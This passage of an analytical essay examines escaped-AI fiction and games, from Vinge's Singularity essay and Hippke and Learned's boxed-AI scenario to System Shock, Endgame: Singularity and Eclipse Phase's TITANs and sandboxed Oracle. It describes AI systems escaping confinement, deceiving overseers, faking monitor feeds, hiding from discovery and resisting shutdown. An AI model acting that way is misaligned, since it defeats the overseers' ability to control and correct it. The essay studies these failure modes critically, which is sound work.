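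The surge also strikes every other civilisation in its path. Ships stop between the stars, automated systems fail, and trillions of people die. James P. Hogan's characters in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* could have cut the power to their whole planet but depended on it too much to do so. Pham does something similar to cutting the power across a large part of the galaxy. Ravna thinks this was in some ways worse than the Blight, and she never finds out whether the surge reached the Blight. The book ends with a message from someone at the edge of the disaster who can get no answer, even from places in the Transcend, which suggests that the surge did reach it.

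### Writing about something cleverer than the writer

In March 1993 Vinge presented an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would fail at that point. Vinge quoted I. J. Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

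The essay also gives a reason a novelist might want the Zones. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place unknowable beings millions of years ahead, but now even travel between planets seemed to belong to a time after superintelligence, when human characters would have little to do.

The Zones move that wall from a date to a place. Powers exist, but only in the Transcend, so a librarian and a medieval army can still affect events elsewhere. An introduction on the site of the novel's publisher, Macmillan, calls the result "a describable universe within which stories can be told". The solution is elegant, but the characters survive because of a law of nature that, as far as anyone knows, the real universe does not have. Their survival is therefore no evidence that real people would do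 as well.

The wall may also be less opaque than Vinge thought. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online debate, one contributor argued that people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without understanding most of their thoughts. Vinge himself writes about the Blight this way. He tells the reader that its feelings are both more and less than human, then offers "horror" and "relief" as approximations. Nobody could follow its planning, but a plot can be built on motives that readers understand, such as its desire to expand and its fear of dying again.

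### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers of his essay to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

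At that ratio, one second for the masters is more than eleven days for the prisoner. If the masters went home for sixteen hours, the prisoner would have about eighteen centuries to prepare before they returned. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman. He remarked that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, might never reach a human insight. He considered the more difficult case to be a "strongly" superhuman mind, which would think better as well as faster.

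The example shows how little the keepers' vigilance might help, but it proves less than Vinge claimed. A prisoner who receives one message a day can study it for centuries and still not know what is outside, because extra time does not supply extra information. The keepers also have to act on the machine's advice. They could refuse anything they did not understand, although they would then lose much of the benefit of having the machine.

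Vinge objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, so competition would lead people to prefer the more dangerous kind. He thought laws against such machines would fail for the same reason, since they would only ensure that somebody else built one first. These are predictions about how companies and governments would behave, and they could be wrong even if his argument about the prisoner was right.

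### Could a message from space do this?

The Straumli researchers' mistake could also happen in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), where reading a long message might require running a program that aliens wrote. Richard Carrigan had proposed examining such messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned (*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, 2018) concluded that no such precaution could guarantee that a complex message was safe, so people could only destroy it or accept some risk. *Eclipse Phase* has a related danger, an alien virus.

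Their argument starts with simple messages. A picture made of black and white dots can be printed on paper, where the only danger is what it means. A threat to blow up the Sun might cause panic, but it could not infect a computer. Longer messages may be compressed, and nobody could carry out billions of decompression steps by hand. Even a common system for typesetting equations is a full programming language, so a document written in it is also a program. The High Lab's researchers made a similar mistake when they treated recipes as mere records.

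Hippke and Learned then imagine a message that offers a "galactic library" in the form of an AI that will answer questions. A government keeps the discovery secret and runs the program in a box on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, which seems a fair trade. It might later approach a guard whose daughter is dying. News of the AI might leak, and people might campaign for its release out of pity or worship. This AI gets out by being useful, whereas the Blight deceives people until it no longer needs them.

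The scenario depends on several assumptions:

- The senders might be hostile. Hippke and Learned note that a harmful message would cost far less than a fleet of warships, but they think hostile senders may be rare.
- People have to talk to the AI, since otherwise they would gain nothing from running it.
- Only one small group has the message. If amateurs could receive it too, no box would help, and an international declaration on SETI already calls for scientists to share such recordings.
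- The chance of escape never becomes negligible.

The last assumption matters most to their claim that the AI will eventually get out. A small yearly risk becomes a certainty only if people keep taking it and never get much better at controlling it. If the chance of escape is p each year, the chance that the AI is still confined after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that falls to about half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero. But if the keepers learn from experience and the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of escape is only about 2%, however long they continue. They could also switch the machine off after a year.

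Hippke and Learned advise humanity not to transmit any programs, but they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that nobody can assess the technical risks beforehand, which they support much better than their estimate of the danger.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) later used their result as support for the view that people may be unable to control superintelligence. But their result is not independent evidence that an AI could talk its way out of a box, because Hippke and Learned based that claim on earlier work about AI, including a 2012 paper that Sandberg co-wrote.

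*On Controllability of AI* also quotes Miller and Felton, who argue from the absence of any sign of aliens. If many civilisations had built a friendly AI and lost control of it, some of those failures might have left traces, but nobody has seen any. Miller and Felton add that earlier civilisations may have decided the attempt was too dangerous. Vinge's novel instead explains the silence by placing Earth in the Slow Zone, which the network's faster-than-light messages cannot reach.

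## 1994 to 2009: escaped AI in games and the arrival of seed AI in Eclipse Phase

Because players will try to stop an escaped AI, a game designer has to decide what the AI can do next, how long it takes and how a player might prevent it. Games about escaped AI therefore included resource requirements, limits and weak points. A novelist can leave these out and let an AI transform itself in seconds, as Vinge did with the Blight.

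### System Shock

In *System Shock* (1994), a video game by Looking Glass, the player's character, a hacker, removes the AI's restraints. According to a heise online retrospective, security staff catch the hacker breaking into the TriOptimum Corporation's network on 7 April 2072. Edward Diego, an executive, offers to drop the charges and provide an advanced neural implant if the hacker shuts down the ethics protocols of SHODAN, the AI that runs the company's Citadel Station, in orbit around Saturn. The hacker agrees, has the surgery and spends six months in a healing coma. By the end of the coma, according to MobyGames' *System Shock* entry, SHODAN has taken over the station and reprogrammed every robot on it.

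In The Register (2012), a reviewer's account of the bargain ends with "How could I refuse?" The player can't refuse, because the deal takes place in an introduction lasting about two minutes, before the player controls anything.

SHODAN spends the rest of the game trying to reach Earth. It prepares to fire the station's mining laser at the planet, so the hacker raises the station's shields and fires the laser into them, destroying the laser. SHODAN has also been using one of the station's gardens to breed a virus that turns people into mutants, so the hacker ejects the garden into space. When SHODAN tries to transmit itself into Earth's computer networks, the hacker blows up the antennas. Finally, the hacker sets the station to self-destruct. The hacker then reaches the bridge, which SHODAN has detached to save itself, and defeats the AI in cyberspace.

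Each plan depends on a piece of equipment that one person can reach and break. That is good game design, but it requires SHODAN to be oddly slow. It has had six months alone with a set of working antennas, but it begins to copy itself to Earth only when the hacker is awake to interfere. Players can also choose beforehand how hard the puzzles and the fighting will be, as SF Encyclopedia's *System Shock* entry notes, so how dangerous SHODAN is depends on their settings.

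The breach is more believable. TriOptimum relied on a set of rules inside the machine, and one corrupt executive and one skilled prisoner were enough to remove them, so SHODAN did not have to outwit anybody.

*System Shock 2* (1999), by Irrational Games and Looking Glass, begins 42 years later. The *Von Braun*, the first ship to travel faster than light, answers a distress signal from a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti, where the ejected garden has landed. SHODAN's experiments have evolved into the Many, a collective organism that takes over the crew, and part of SHODAN has also survived. The player is a soldier who wakes with implants and no memory and follows radio instructions from a scientist, Janice Polito. Polito is dead, and SHODAN has been imitating her. SHODAN wants the player to destroy the Many, which have turned against it, so SHODAN and the player are allies for most of the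 game. Once the Many are gone, SHODAN uses the ship's drive to start rewriting reality. The player seems to destroy it, but in the last scene it has taken over the body of a woman who escaped.

Tau Ceti is about 12 light-years away, so the garden must have averaged more than a quarter of the speed of light to get there within 42 years, which is remarkably fast for a detached greenhouse. If one accepts that, ejecting it was a reasonable decision. It saved Earth in 2072, but it also left the experiment where nobody would check on it, and the separation lasted only until people built a faster ship.

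### The Xenon

The German developer Egosoft began its X series with *X: Beyond the Frontier* (1999). In the series' backstory, people deliberately send self-replicating robot ships through a network of jump gates to terraform distant planets (make them habitable). A faulty software update makes the ships treat inhabited planets as if they still needed terraforming. They devastate the colonies and then turn on Earth. A commander, Nathan R. Gunne, lures them away through the gate near Earth, and the destruction of that gate cuts the planet off. On the other side, the machines develop into the Xenon, an intelligent and hostile machine species that players still fight in the later games.

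Unlike Jack Williamson's humanoids, which were dangerous because nobody could correct them, the terraformers go wrong because of an update from their makers. Being able to update every ship at once helps protect against design errors, but it also lets a new error reach the whole fleet. The makers would have been safer if they had tried the update on a few ships first.

Unchecked replication by the Xenon would also end the game quickly. If one ship built a copy of itself every year, and each copy did the same, there would be more than a million ships after twenty years. The designers therefore make the Xenon expand slowly enough for a trader with a few armed ships to survive nearby. The Xenon's weakness reflects what players will tolerate more than how self-replicating machines would behave.

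### Playing the AI in Endgame: Singularity

*Endgame: Singularity* (2005) is a free strategy game in which the player is the AI. According to Debian's *singularity* manual page, the AI came into being by accident, "through a logic error with recursion and self-modifying code". It has to escape its computer, then the Earth and eventually the universe. Nobody has tried to contain it because nobody knows it exists, and like Vinge's Mailman, it is safe as long as it stays undiscovered.

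The AI begins with two bases in North America. Each base houses computers, and the player divides their processing power between research and jobs that earn money for more computers. Launchpad's *Binary package “singularity” in ubuntu noble* also mentions robots, which let the AI act on the physical world. Some research is possible only away from Earth, but the AI must do other research before it can build a base there, so it reaches space gradually.

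People destroy any base they suspect. The game keeps a separate suspicion score for the news media, scientists, covert agencies and the general public. Every day, each group has a small chance of discovering each base, and that chance grows with the group's suspicion. When a group discovers a base, the AI loses it and the group becomes more suspicious, although suspicion fades if the AI stays quiet. The player loses if any group becomes completely convinced or if the AI has no working computers left.

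Growing therefore means taking more risk. Suppose every base has a 1% chance of discovery each day (a round number, not the game's own).

| Bases | Chance that nobody finds any of them in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 5% |

A single base is the hardest to find, but losing it ends the game, so the player needs a few spares and a good reason for each one beyond that. The game treats hiding more carefully than most novels do, and it gives the AI a reason to grow slowly even if self-improvement is easy. This assumes that people who find a base can easily destroy it, which is not true of the authorities who try to destroy the AI in *The Adolescence of P-1*.

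In Endgame: Singularity, the player makes the AI's plans, so the AI never becomes cleverer than a human. The game therefore doesn't simulate a true AI in the respect that matters most for an intelligence explosion, although the project's website, *Simulation of an AI*, describes it as doing so. Extra computers speed the AI's progress through a list of inventions that the developers wrote in advance, but they don't give it better ideas about where to hide. The player has one superhuman advantage, the ability to pause the world and think for as long as necessary. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner has almost the same ability.

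### The TITANs and the Fall

*Eclipse Phase* is a tabletop role-playing game in which each player speaks for one character, and a gamemaster describes the world and decides how it responds. Boyle, Cross and colleagues (2009) wrote the first edition's rulebook and included "seed AI", a term then about ten years old, in its glossary. They wrote that such an AI could "reach god-like levels of intelligence".

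In the setting, people can copy their minds and download them into new bodies. The characters usually work for Firewall, a secret organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Ten years earlier, humanity lost a war against a group of seed AIs called the TITANs, which survivors call the Fall.

TITAN stands for Total Information Tactical Awareness Network. Hogan's novel also has a network called TITAN, perhaps by coincidence, and the full name seems to echo Total Information Awareness, a real American surveillance programme that Congress stopped funding in 2003. In the first edition, the US Department of Defense builds the TITANs to fight other countries' computer networks and makes them self-improving so that they can overcome new defences. Only part of the system is active, and only for defence, until wars break out around the world and the military brings the rest online. A "hard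 takeoff", or fast takeoff, follows.

For the first few days nobody suspects that the TITANs exist. They are curious, neither friendly nor hostile. They study human history, follow people's networks into space and quietly take whatever resources they need. They also start government projects, which officials assume are legitimate because the paperwork follows the proper procedures. This may be the most plausible breach in the book, because a bureaucracy that checks whether a request has the right form can't easily tell that no person made it.

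The wars conceal the TITANs' other activities, as governments blame each other for attacks on their networks and nobody knows who runs the automatic factories reported to be making robot weapons. The TITANs then attack openly with war machines, plagues and swarms of microscopic robots. They forcibly copy millions of human minds, some from heads that flying drones have cut off and carried to a processing site. People keep fighting each other throughout, and their own nuclear strikes kill millions.

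Then, within about a week, the TITANs leave and the attacks stop. They leave behind the Pandora Gates, named after the moon of Saturn where people find the first one. Each gate is a cage of black metal arms around a sphere of darkness. Anyone who steps into the sphere comes out of a similar gate in another star system, apparently instantly. The gates have built-in lists of destinations, but explorers have to try each destination to find out whether it is a habitable planet or the atmosphere of a star.

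In the X games, too, machines leave Earth alone after passing through a gate, but people trick them into going, whereas nobody makes the TITANs leave. The TITANs had also begun turning Iapetus, another of Saturn's moons, into a giant computer but abandoned it unfinished, according to Eclipse Phase's second-edition *Timeline*.

### The Prometheans

Years before the Fall, researchers at the Singularity Foundation secretly built the Prometheans, seed AIs that predated the TITANs. They designed the Prometheans to regard themselves as part of the human family and to act in its interests. They increased the AIs' abilities in small steps, hoping the Prometheans could deal with any unfriendly AI that somebody else built. The foundation closely resembles the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, and it used his term "friendly AI" for what it was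 trying to build.

The Prometheans fight the TITANs during the Fall and may save humanity from extinction. Afterwards they help create Firewall but hide even from most of its members, because survivors of the Fall would probably react badly to learning that other seed AIs exist.

The Prometheans and the TITANs differ in more than the goals their builders gave them. The Prometheans grew slowly and in private, among people who were teaching them human values, while the TITANs grew within days in the middle of a war. Any one of these differences might have been enough by itself to produce the same ending. Good goals also don't fully protect the Prometheans, because the TITANs destroy some of them and an alien virus takes over others. The survivors stay in isolated, well-defended systems and are cautious about improving themselves further, which is rare for machines in fiction. Chalmers allowed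 that some machines might hold back in this way.

The Prometheans might not stay friendly as they improved. In *Friendly Seed Artificial Intelligence*, a thread on the game's forum, a player called root went through a list of requirements for a friendly AI. One was "conservation of friendliness", meaning the AI must want to pass its values on to whatever it creates. The Prometheans already disagree among themselves and occasionally act against each other, so their values have either changed or were never identical.

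The designers came to trust the Prometheans less over time. Eclipse Phase's *The Prometheans*, from the second edition, describes them as AIs with various origins, some of them unknown, that are "at least moderately friendly" to humanity. Few people in Firewall know about them, and some of those who do have doubts. Firewall exists to protect people from seed AIs, among other things, but it would quickly collapse without the Prometheans, which are seed AIs themselves.

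### Who was to blame

Most people in the setting blame the TITANs for the Fall. The rulebook's gamemaster chapter, which begins by warning players not to read it, explains what really happened.

1. An ancient alien civilisation, known only as the ETI (for "extraterrestrial intelligence"), has sent self-replicating probes to every star system in the galaxy. They lie dormant and wait for signs of a self-improving machine.
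2. The TITANs learn everything that humanity can teach them and begin to look elsewhere. They notice subtle clues that something has interfered with the solar system.
3. They send drones to investigate and find a buried alien device. Their attempts to open it release the Exsurgent virus.
4. Within days the virus has reprogrammed them. The attacks on humanity follow.
5. The virus also spreads to people, through disease, microscopic robots and "basilisk hacks", which are sights or sounds that can disable or rewrite a brain.

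The game's title refers to this virus. According to the game's chapter on themes, an eclipse phase in biology is the period after a virus infects a cell but before any sign of it appears.

The trap resembles the archive that releases Vinge's Blight, except that it lures the AI rather than the researchers. The trap also explains why the galaxy seems so empty: other species built seed AIs, which found the probes, and most of those species died out. In Hippke and Learned's scenario, people can protect themselves by declining to run a program from space, but the TITANs' builders don't get that choice because their machines find the program without their knowledge.

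This explanation is comforting in a way, because it moves much of the blame from the builders to something outside. If the virus caused the attacks, the Department of Defense built an AI that was too curious, near a trap that nobody knew about, rather than one that hated people or wanted to wipe them out. The designers write that there is no saying how the TITANs would have turned out without the virus. A more careful team might have done no better, since the virus also infected some of the Prometheans.

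But the virus excuses the builders only for the massacre and hardly for the escape, because they had lost control of the TITANs before it appeared. The TITANs were already taking resources, running secret projects and sending out drones without authorisation, and one of those drone searches found the device. The virus changed how they used the freedom they already had. The designers also write that the military had built in drives for self-protection and for overcoming opposition, as well as loyalty to one side, and that the TITANs would probably not have stayed friendly even without the virus.

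Players interpret the game differently depending on how much of this they learn. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes a world threatened by its inability to control its own technologies, which fits the public history of the Fall better than the secret one. In *Titterings of the TITANS*, on the game's forum, a fan posting as GregH suspected that there was more to the story than AIs acting out *The Terminator* and asked whether the designers would reveal the real reasons. Rob Boyle, one of the game's creators, replied that the rulebook gave the designers' version but left some of it open for gamemasters to change.

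The game leaves the aliens' motives open. They may want to prevent rivals, weed out aggressive species, or absorb different ways of thinking. In "Enlightenment", one of the options for gamemasters, the virus gives the TITANs a better understanding of the universe instead of corrupting them, and they conclude logically that they should take as many minds as they can and leave. This version puts much of the responsibility back on the people who built an AI capable of reaching that conclusion.

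### What the second edition changed

The second edition of Eclipse Phase came out in 2019. Its publisher announced that very little of the setting had changed and that most of the revisions corrected the science. The main events are largely unchanged, but several details of the TITANs' history are different.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| The TITANs' original purpose | Fighting enemy computer networks | Watching for threats at home and abroad, to help an authoritarian government keep power |
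| When they began to exceed their limits | During the wars at the start of the Fall | Possibly years before the Fall |
| Length of the Fall | More than a year of attacks | Two years |
| Survivors | Fewer than one person in eight | About one in twenty |
| Origin of the Prometheans | The Singularity Foundation | Various, in some cases unknown |
| Suggested motives for the aliens | Five | Six |

*The TITANs' Legacy*, a chapter in Eclipse Phase, gives the TITANs a new purpose. Officials wanted them to spy on their own citizens, and the TITANs collect financial reports, medical records, search queries and much else. This makes the builders look considerably worse than an army that builds a dangerous weapon in a desperate war, which has at least some excuse. The same chapter mentions evidence that the TITANs had been improving their own hardware for years. If that is right, the takeoff began slowly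 and the builders had years to notice it, although the timeline in the same edition still has the TITANs going unsuspected for only a few days.

The sixth motive in Eclipse Phase's *The ETI* is overprotectiveness. The aliens have watched many civilisations destroy themselves in war, so they rescue promising young machine minds and regard the species that built them as expendable. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, which smothered people to protect them, these aliens protect the machines and let people die.

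The second edition's timeline also includes rival AIs. The TITANs disable 100 Flowers, a Chinese network equivalent to themselves, and attack other projects to build a superintelligence. Only the Singularity Foundation's project survives. The attacks make sense, since another superintelligence would be the most serious obstacle the TITANs could face. They also mean that governments racing to build such machines would gain no protection from each having one. In *Colossus*, the American and Soviet computers are in the same position but join forces.

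### Why the TITANs have no statistics

In a role-playing game, statistics are the numbers that describe what a character can do. *Eclipse Phase* gives skills as percentages, so a character with a skill of 70 succeeds by rolling 70 or less on dice that give a number from 0 to 99, before any adjustments for difficulty. Durability sets how much damage something can take. In the first edition, one of the TITANs' warbots has a skill of 70 with guns and a durability of 80, so players can work out roughly how dangerous it is and how many hits they need to stop it.

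Neither edition has such numbers for the TITANs, which are as powerful as the gamemaster needs them to be. The designers compare them to natural forces, "as inscrutable as the universe and as unstoppable as gravity". They are too large to fit into a body. Players are supposed to meet only the TITANs' machines, their human puppets and much-reduced copies of them.

Any number would give the players a chance of winning, because somebody would eventually roll well. The scale is also unsuitable because it measures people and ordinary machines, and a very good human expert is already most of the way up it. Eclipse Phase's *The Exsurgent Virus* treats the virus similarly. A single digital copy has a durability of 60 and a player can destroy it, but the virus as a whole is undefeatable.

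The designers treat spacecraft in a similar way. The first edition has few statistics for them, and the designers advise gamemasters to handle battles between ships as part of the plot, because they are so deadly that a few bad rolls could kill everyone. A TITAN would also end the game if the rules applied to it normally.

The drawback is that the rules contain no theory of what a superintelligence can do. The numbers in *Endgame: Singularity* may be wrong, but players can examine them and argue that hiding should be harder or research slower. Making an AI always as strong as the story needs comes close to writing good-story bias into the rules. That is reasonable for a game, but it means the speed of the TITANs' rise isn't an estimate of how quickly a real AI could gain power.

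The gamemaster can also decide what stopped the TITANs, and the second edition lists rumours to choose from. The TITANs may have started fighting among themselves, collected all the minds they wanted or noticed a more urgent threat somewhere else. The Factors, amoeba-like alien traders, may also have had a way to switch them off. The Factors arrive after the Fall and warn people never to build self-improving AI or use the gates. People keep using the gates, and Sandberg's researchers ignore the warning about AI.

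## 2010: Think Before Asking, an adventure about an oracle that gets loose

Ten years after the Fall, building a seed AI is a serious crime in the world of *Eclipse Phase*, but Naos, a minor company on the Moon, builds one anyway. Naos sells AI, security software and military automation, and newer competitors on Mars and Venus are taking its business. Toshiro Driscoll-Toyoda, one of its senior researchers, has repeatedly proposed building an oracle. Similar attempts on Earth failed, but he argues that better simulated worlds and new theorems about motivation have made success more likely. Management secretly approves the plan and names it Project Wolf-father.

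The company wants an edge over its rivals, but Driscoll-Toyoda has another motive. He worked on AI for the US government before the Fall and suspects, without any evidence, that he helped create the TITANs. He thinks they are still dangerous and that people will need a superintelligence on their side to retake the Earth. Sandberg writes him as a man who puts safety before speed and knows he may be making the same mistake again.

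### The moon and its safeguards

Fornjot is a real moon of Saturn, an icy body about 6 km across that orbits some 21 million km from the planet. In the adventure, a Christian sect of 20 people lives there with some large computers. Naos hires mercenaries, who pose as fellow Christians offering to upgrade the base, then take it over and put the members' minds into storage. The research team moves into the members' bodies, which all look like little girls, and keeps sending out the sect's usual religious messages. The sect believed that the universe was a stack of simulated worlds with angels as its operating system, and the team builds something much like that in the sect's computers.

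The researchers on Fornjot are copies. The originals monitor the project from Anbar Station, which orbits the Moon. Naos has edited the copies' memories so that they can't reveal who employs them, and considers the copies as expendable as the clones in *Destination: Void*. One researcher, an expert in editing minds, argues that the team has a duty to restore the sect's members afterwards. Most of the others agree, and nobody mentions that Naos will probably destroy the whole base when the project ends.

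Driscoll-Toyoda calls the technical problem a gorgon in a box. The researchers need to know what the gorgon is doing, but her face would turn them to stone, and she may try to show it to them. The comparison is nearly literal in this setting, where a basilisk hack can do much the same. His solution is to let out very little information and pass it through layers the Oracle can't study in advance.

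1. The Oracle runs inside a simulated world and answers questions there.
2. A gatekeeper AI checks each answer and rewrites it in other words. The team generates a new gatekeeper every time, so the Oracle can't design an attack to fit it.
3. Some answers may be dangerous because of what they mean, whatever their wording. Simulated researchers, who don't know that they are simulated, therefore receive the answers first, like canaries in a mine.
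4. Another AI watches those researchers for odd behaviour. If it finds any, the next level out freezes the simulation, and the team starts again.
5. Each level can imitate a different kind of computer, so that learning to break one is little help with the next.

According to the EA Forum, Sandberg was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he also worked on oracles as an academic, so these precautions are serious ideas as well as details of the adventure.

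Two scenes at the start of the adventure show the system in use. In the first, Driscoll-Toyoda and his software assistant, Iz, notice a suspicious trend in one simulation and prepare to erase it. Before they can, the AI inside overwrites part of his brain. Everything then goes blank because he and Iz are in a simulation themselves, and the level above has frozen it. In the second scene, another Driscoll-Toyoda hears that the inner world failed after 54 hours. His Iz passes data from that run to the software that the next team will use, then briefly wonders whether this base is a simulation too. This thought somehow lets the Oracle seize Iz, and everything goes blank again.

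The second scene may reveal a flaw in the design. Driscoll-Toyoda tells his managers that one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, is safe. He also warns them that anyone who repeats an observation and combines the bits might assemble a portrait of the gorgon. Twenty such answers can distinguish more than a million messages. Iz carries data from each failed run into the next, so the restarts are not really fresh. Sandberg doesn't give this as the cause of the escape, but it is the kind of leak the design was supposed to prevent.

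### The question behind the questions

The team starts work in mid-February, and the disaster comes about fifteen weeks later. One version of the Oracle realises that all its tests are parts of a larger question that nobody has asked it. Its purpose is to answer questions, so it sets out to answer this one. It breaks through every level of simulation into the real base, scans the researchers' brains and finds that they have wanted to know all along whether anyone can make a safe oracle. It reports "No" and waits for the next question.

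That answer is a single bit, the amount Driscoll-Toyoda had judged safe. His precautions dealt mainly with what the Oracle might send out, but the damage came from what it did to find the answer.

The Oracle had existed only in simulations, so it also had to make sure that it had reached the real world. To check, it built a fragile machine that uses loops in time to perform calculations that no finite computer could. The machine looks like a caricature of a human made of stacked disks, and nobody on Fornjot can understand it. It probably fell apart once it had done its job. The Oracle needed it only because the researchers had worked so hard to deceive it about where it was.

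While the Oracle works, it stops the researchers from interfering. It then delivers its full report into their brains. Ke Hellebore, the youngest, goes out through an airlock without a spacesuit. Julius Gowda, the security chief, loses his mind, copies himself into about ten of the childlike bodies and becomes a choir that believes it is the sect. The copies hunt the others to purify them. The man who designed the nested worlds locks himself in with drugs and alcohol because the report has disproved his life's work. The Oracle bears them no ill will, but it doesn't take their health into account when it answers.

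### Why everything failed at once

| Safeguard | What Naos expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and secrecy | Nobody else would be near a failure | True, but nobody else noticed the failure either |
| Nested simulations | An outer level would freeze an escaping AI | The Oracle broke through all of them |
| The copied researchers | They would trigger the self-destruct | The Oracle hacked their implants |
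| A small nuclear charge beside the reactor | Any researcher, and several programs, could set it off | The Oracle erased the trigger software, and a robot it had hacked guards the charge |
| Microscopic bugs throughout the base | They would warn Anbar | The Oracle jams them, and Anbar sees a simulation in which all is well |
| A hidden antimatter warhead | Anbar would set it off | It still works, but Anbar sees no reason to use it |

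The six layers of protection are not independent, since nearly all rely on software or sensors within the Oracle's reach. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing independently, all six would fail together once in a million attempts. But if one successful break-in disables everything, the chance of disaster is the chance of that break-in.

The warhead should have been the exception. It sits under several metres of ice outside the base, and neither the researchers nor the security AI know about it. Its trigger uses quantum entanglement, which in *Eclipse Phase* can carry a message faster than light, although real entanglement can't. An ordinary alarm from Saturn to the Moon, and an order in reply, would take two to three hours. Naos avoided this delay, but people on Anbar still had to decide when to fire, based on reports from the place they might have to destroy. A timer set to destroy the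 moon on a fixed date would have needed no reports, but it would also have ended the research on that date, and the Oracle might have found the timer.

The warhead also causes the next danger, because it attracts visitors.

### The visitors

A detector in a port near Saturn records gamma rays from the passing warhead in January. Five months later someone examines the data, and Firewall, the secret organisation the players work for, wants to know who would pay for a faster-than-light trigger. Its agent, who appears as Leonardo da Vinci inside a computer game, sends the players to find out.

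Most of the first half is detective work on Phelan's Recourse, a lawless swarm of space habitats. The shuttle that carried the warhead also carried biologists, a trade delegation and some quiet Christian engineers. The biologists and the traders left without cargo. The engineers, who are the mercenaries in disguise, kept theirs in a warehouse and later took it to Fornjot. The pilot who flew them there lives in a habitat built like a haunted house, whose owner tries to catch ghosts in used brain implants. She remembers that her passengers prayed a lot and came back without their equipment.

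The players then reach Fornjot, where Hellebore's body drifts outside the airlock. The Oracle has become part of the base's computer network, and rebooting every machine would only bring it back. But it ignores anything it doesn't regard as a question and won't defend itself while it waits, although security robots and other leftovers of the escape may still attack. Visitors who understood this could search for the warhead, break its containment by hand and destroy the Oracle.

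People looking for a warhead tend to ask where it is. The Oracle might answer at once, or it might first scan the speaker's brain to find out what the question means. If someone asked whether there is a God, it would probably scan their brain too, and might then search the universe for an answer or remake the universe to produce one. Sandberg specifies that it won't reply "Now there is", a reference to Fredric Brown's 1954 story "Answer", in which a newly built supercomputer gives roughly that reply and kills the man who tries to switch it off. Sandberg's Oracle does not boast, and it would kill people only if they got in its way.

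### The digits of pi

The most dangerous question that Sandberg mentions is a harmless-sounding request for digits of pi. If someone asks it, the Oracle will probably start a plan to turn the solar system, and then the galaxy, into "matrioshka brains", hypothetical computers built as nested shells around stars to use all their light. Apart from the name, they are unrelated to the nested simulations on Fornjot.

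The reasoning is short:

1. The visitor doesn't say how many digits to find.
2. Pi is irrational, so there is no last one.
3. More computing power yields more digits, and the Oracle can make computers out of whatever matter is available.
4. Anyone who interrupts the work leaves the answer less complete, so the Oracle stops them.

People have done the same thing on a smaller scale. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) describes the current record of 314 trillion digits. One server computed them in nearly 110 days, at about 33 million digits a second, using 2.1 petabytes of working storage. Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* notes that engineers have kept computing more digits even though pi never ends. They have no practical use for the result. ScienceAlert's *Pi Day* gives NASA's estimate that about 37 decimal places are enough to calculate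 the distance around the observable universe with an error no bigger than a hydrogen atom.

Suppose a server like that has a mass of 100 kg and that twice as many digits need twice as many servers. Turning all the planets of the solar system into servers would allow about 84 doublings of the record, and using all the stars in the galaxy would allow about 130. The Oracle would then have fewer than 10⁵⁴ digits, with infinitely many still to find. No amount of material would be enough, so a machine with this goal would have no reason to stop at Saturn.

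The Oracle has no wish to leave Fornjot, unlike the AI in most escape stories, which wants to get out while people try to stop it. The visitors would send it into space themselves by asking for something that the moon is too small to supply. If they asked for only the first 40 decimals, the Oracle would finish immediately.

However, the galactic disaster requires the Oracle to take an idle request for digits of pi literally, which is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's own account of it. The Oracle scans people's brains to find out what they mean, which is how it discovered the researchers' unstated question. If it scanned the person asking for pi, it would presumably find that they wanted a dozen or so digits. It might still take the request literally if it scans only when a question seems unclear, and Sandberg does make it extremely naive about the real world. But then it would have to look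 for hidden meanings in an elaborate series of tests and still miss the obvious meaning of a simple request.

### What follows from wanting to answer well

Much of the Oracle's behaviour does follow from its goal. A machine whose only goal is to answer correctly has a reason to gather information and computing power, and to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished, even if it has no fear of death. In *AI motivations*, a thread on the *Eclipse Phase* forum, Pop Rivett argued that an AI would resist being switched off only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Another player, Cray, replied that an AI with any task would learn to count its own destruction as a failure at the task. Sandberg, who posts there as Arenamontanus, recommended a paper in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that advanced AIs will generally try to preserve themselves and their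 values, improve themselves and acquire more resources.

The Oracle fits this argument while it is answering a question, but hardly at all while it waits for one. If its goal covered every question it might ever receive, it would need to survive until the next one, so it would defend itself all the time. It might even start looking for people to question it. Sandberg avoids this by choosing a goal that covers only one question at a time. That goal is coherent and safer, since people get a chance to destroy the machine between questions. The players have that chance only because Naos happened to build a machine that has no reason to defend itself when idle.

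Driscoll-Toyoda proposed a machine that would answer questions and *not* act in the real world. Sandberg writes that the project succeeded perfectly, because the Oracle has little personality and does nothing until somebody asks. But it acts in the real world as soon as someone asks it a question. The researchers seem to have chosen to build the goal of answering into the machine and to rely on walls around it to stop it from acting. An oracle that also had the goal of leaving the world alone, or of staying within a fixed budget of time and equipment, would have a reason to stop. The story never addresses the difficult problem of whether anyone could define "leaving the world alone" precisely enough.

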